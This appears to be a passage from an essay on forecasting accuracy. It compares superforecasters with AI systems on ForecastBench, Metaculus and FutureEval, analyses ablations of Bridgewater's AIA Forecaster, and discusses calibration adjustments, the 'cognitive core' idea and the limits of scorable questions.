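In the last row, half the improvement comes from less noise, about a third from less bias and about a sixth from more information. The training worked almost entirely by making forecasts less erratic, although it was meant to correct biases such as ignoring how often similar events have happened before. Satopää and colleagues conclude that superforecasters succeed more by reducing random error than by interpreting the news unusually well.

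Some of this follows from how the project chose superforecasters, since people with erratic forecasts rarely finish in the top 2%. This selection can't explain the effect of training, which the project assigned at random.

The results somewhat favour judgement over breadth of reading, because part of what counts as information in this model is good judgement. A forecaster gains a lot of information by recognising the one article that matters, and none by reading a hundred irrelevant ones, which add noise if they influence her forecasts. But all the participants could read much the same public news, so the tournament doesn't show how well a superforecaster would do without it.

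### How good AI forecasters are now

Two papers from 2024 compared language models with human forecasters, though their results are now out of date. *Wisdom of the silicon crowd* reported that the average forecast of twelve language models rivalled that of a human crowd. *ForecastBench* introduced an ongoing test that uses only questions whose answers nobody knows yet, and reported that superforecasters were still ahead of the best models.

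In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, announced that several AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). The best system, made by Cassi AI, was not statistically distinguishable from the superforecasters (p = 0.41). AI systems had already matched them in May on questions about data series such as share prices, where it helps to look up a lot of numbers. Cassi AI's system now also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets and similar websites. Many of these questions were about one-off events.

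The superforecasters in this comparison made their forecasts in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment, the superforecasters' company, which has a commercial interest in the result, objects in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems keep improving while the human baseline stays fixed. The institute accepts that its estimate becomes less reliable over time and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

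The market questions are also a problem, because ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price, which already pools what many traders know. ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by 11 August 2026, and Dominus (2026) calculates that 442 of them scored worse than they would have by repeating that price. None of the 527 did significantly better than the price once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, so a tie between them is weaker evidence about independent judgement than it seems.

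In September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth in the contest, which is seasonal and open to anyone. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. It beat entries from four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. But Hindustan Times points out that the people who enter aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters.

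*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a newer contest with a stronger human team, in which ten professional forecasters chosen by Metaculus competed against a team of the ten best bots. On a scale where zero is a tie and negative numbers mean that the humans won, the bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 that summer. The last gap is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). Scored individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

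In the same contest, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, much worse than the team of ten. Similarly, on an early set of ForecastBench questions, the median forecast of about eight superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.111, better than the 0.145 for the median of about 49 members of the public. Both results fit the earlier research on select crowds.

### Changing one part at a time

Contest rankings don't show why an AI system does well. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), from the newsletter *Telling the Future*, a forecaster who works with the forecasting startup Preseen thinks the main reason is research. An AI system can do in half an hour what would take him a week, such as reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic. He used to think that hard-to-quantify judgement mattered more. He says people often use it as a substitute for analysis they don't have time to do, and an AI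 system can do that analysis.

Researchers at Bridgewater, an investment firm, tested this by adding and removing parts of their own system (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025, *AIA Forecaster*). Ten copies of a language model research a question separately. A supervisor, also a language model, then looks for disagreements among the copies and runs further searches to settle them. Finally, a formula adjusts the probability. The table gives Brier scores on 498 ForecastBench questions.

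| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Letting the models search for news | 0.1230 | 0.1140 |
| Averaging ten forecasts instead of using one | 0.1182 | 0.1140 |
| Adding the supervisor to the average | 0.1140 | 0.1125 |
| Adjusting the probabilities | 0.1140 | 0.1076 |

(The final score of 0.1076 is also that of the complete system, so the supervisor may deserve some of the credit for the last improvement.)

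Search gave the largest single improvement, 0.0090. The other three changes together improved a single forecast with search by slightly more, from 0.1182 to 0.1076.

Search also helped more when the model could adapt its queries as it went along. With one search provider, the score was 0.1174 when the model wrote three queries in advance and 0.1140 when it chose each query in light of earlier results. With a weaker provider, the scores were 0.1217 and 0.1182. Adapting the queries lowered the score by about 0.0034 with either provider, whereas searching with fixed queries through the weaker provider lowered it by only 0.0013. Earlier studies had found that search didn't help at all, which Alur and colleagues attribute partly to simple search methods.

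All 498 questions were old, so a search could turn up a page that gave away the answer. Alur and colleagues estimate that 1.65% of search results gave away an answer. When they dropped every result that looked suspicious, the score barely changed, from 0.1159 to 0.1161.

Answers can't leak into a test on questions that are still open. Alur and colleagues forecast 64 such questions in August 2025, and their system scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without (lower is better). Saying 50% every time would have scored 0.25, so the system without search must often have been confident and wrong. It had no information from after its training, and the final formula may have pushed its outdated guesses further towards 0 or 100%. The sample is small, but the gap is large enough to suggest that good judgement can't make up for a lack of recent information.

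A market price can replace some of this research. On 76 questions from prediction markets, the model scored 0.116 with neither search nor the price, 0.103 with the price alone, 0.085 with search alone and 0.075 with both (lower is better). The market price, used directly as the forecast, scored 0.096. So without search, the model would have done better by copying the price than by combining it with its own judgement.

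On a harder set of market questions, the system was less accurate than the market price (0.126 against 0.111, where lower is better). But an average of the two that gave the system a third of the weight scored 0.106, better than either alone. The system evidently made different mistakes from the traders, and adding a less accurate source can improve an average when its errors are different enough.

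### Combining and adjusting forecasts

Averaging forecasts mostly removes noise. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found that this accounts for almost all the accuracy gained by simple averages of human forecasts, while prediction markets also reduce bias and extract more information. Repeated runs of one AI system share most of their knowledge, so adding more runs soon stops improving accuracy. In Alur and colleagues' tests, most of the improvement came with the first five forecasts. *CHAIN* (2026), which tests a different forecasting method, also reports only small gains from averaging five forecasts by the same model.

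A language model that read all ten arguments did worse than a plain average of the forecasts, which ignores the arguments. The average scored 0.1140, where lower is better. The model scored 0.1191 when asked to pick the best of the ten forecasts and 0.1168 when asked to write its own after reading them. It gave too much weight to unusual opinions. The supervisor did beat the average, but it could look up the facts in dispute, and the system used its revisions only when the supervisor was highly confident in them.

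The final adjustment corrects a fault in judgement without adding any evidence. According to Alur and colleagues, language models hedge towards 50%, probably because of how developers tune them on human ratings. To correct this, the researchers use Platt scaling, which in their system multiplies the log odds by √3, turning a forecast of 60% into 67% and one of 80% into 92%. For forecasts of 80%, the adjustment improves the average Brier score only if the events happen more than about 86% of the time. It would make a well-calibrated forecaster's scores worse, so developers have to check that their system is too cautious before they use it.

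Extra information can also make forecasts worse. *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (2026) examined forecasts about territory in the war in Ukraine. Giving language models English-language news made them too likely to predict that places would be captured, and made their errors more variable. Adding Ukrainian sources reduced both problems. Two of the models had the same training data, but the English-language news biased the one that reasoned at greater length five times as much as the other. The paper calls this analysis exploratory, but it suggests that careful reasoning from one-sided evidence can lead further from the truth.

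*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) applied Satopää and colleagues' three-way split to a language model. Training that rewarded a good Brier score improved the forecasts mainly by increasing information and hardly reduced noise, whereas training that rewarded a good logarithmic score reduced noise much more. Machines and people may therefore improve their forecasts mainly in different ways. The versions of the model presumably differed only in how training rewarded them, so the extra information would have come from better use of the same evidence.

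### A small model that looks things up

If search can supply the facts, a model might not need to memorise so many. In 2025 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, proposed that developers aim for a "cognitive core", a model of perhaps a few billion parameters that lacks most of the encyclopedic knowledge of today's models but can still reason. It might recognise the name of William the Conqueror but look up the date he died. Karpathy suspects that today's models rely too much on what they have memorised, which makes them worse at problems unlike anything on the internet.

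The best objection is that judging what is relevant requires background knowledge. If a doctor assessing a new sleeping pill remembers that an older drug of the same type damaged memory, she will ask whether anyone has tested the new pill for this effect. A model without knowledge of the older drug might search for side effects, read about dizziness and stop. Background knowledge also helps a model notice implausible figures, which it would otherwise have no reason to check.

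A defender of the core can reply that the model could first read a general review of sleeping pills and then choose better questions. The self-directed searches in Alur and colleagues' system work a little like this. But someone must already have written the review, and the model must know enough to understand it. The disagreement is about how much knowledge a core needs. Karpathy himself accepts that it would need some, because a model that had to look everything up couldn't think for long without stopping.

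Forecasting offers evidence that both information and judgement matter. The test on open questions shows how poorly a model can forecast when it relies on memorised knowledge that is out of date. Alur and colleagues also note that subject specialists are often poor forecasters in their own fields, so knowing a great deal isn't enough. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) reports that reasoning isn't enough either. In its tests, six models scored between 0.45 and 0.52 on yes-or-no questions about future science, after correction for some models' tendency to answer mostly yes or mostly no. Random guessing would score 0.50.

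None of these experiments varied how much a model had memorised while keeping its reasoning and search tools the same. Researchers could do this by training two models that reason equally well on puzzles needing no outside facts, one with far more general knowledge than the other. Both models would then answer the same forecasting questions with the help of search. If the less knowledgeable model did worse, researchers could give it the other model's queries. If it then caught up, it hadn't known what to search for, but if it was still behind, it probably couldn't interpret what it found.

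### Beliefs that nobody can score

Contests need questions that can be settled soon, with answers that everyone will accept. *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, by the superforecasters' company Good Judgment, points out that the ForecastBench questions settled so far are mostly those with the shortest time horizons. The Metaculus Cup covers four months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the startup Mantic, believes that people are still better than AI at forecasting years ahead, though good AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to test this properly.

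Policy decisions often depend on conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if a particular party won an election. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, published in November 2026, says that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Even a correct conditional forecast may not show that the condition causes the outcome. If doctors prescribe a sleeping pill mostly to older patients, we should expect more memory loss among people who take it, whether or not the pill causes it.

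A good record of forecasting elections and inflation is some reason to trust a system on other subjects, but Alur and colleagues caution that even superforecasters' skill doesn't necessarily carry over from one field to another. Forecasting contests also can't test many contested beliefs, such as whether a war was just, because no later event will settle them.

People can turn parts of some disputes into forecasts. Those who disagree about the sleeping pill could each give a probability that a large trial, due to report in 2028, will find worse memory among patients who took it. If they expect different results, the trial's result will support one side. But someone who thinks the pill is safe and that rival companies have rigged the trial would also predict that it will find worse memory, and she could get an excellent Brier score without changing her mind about the pill's safety.
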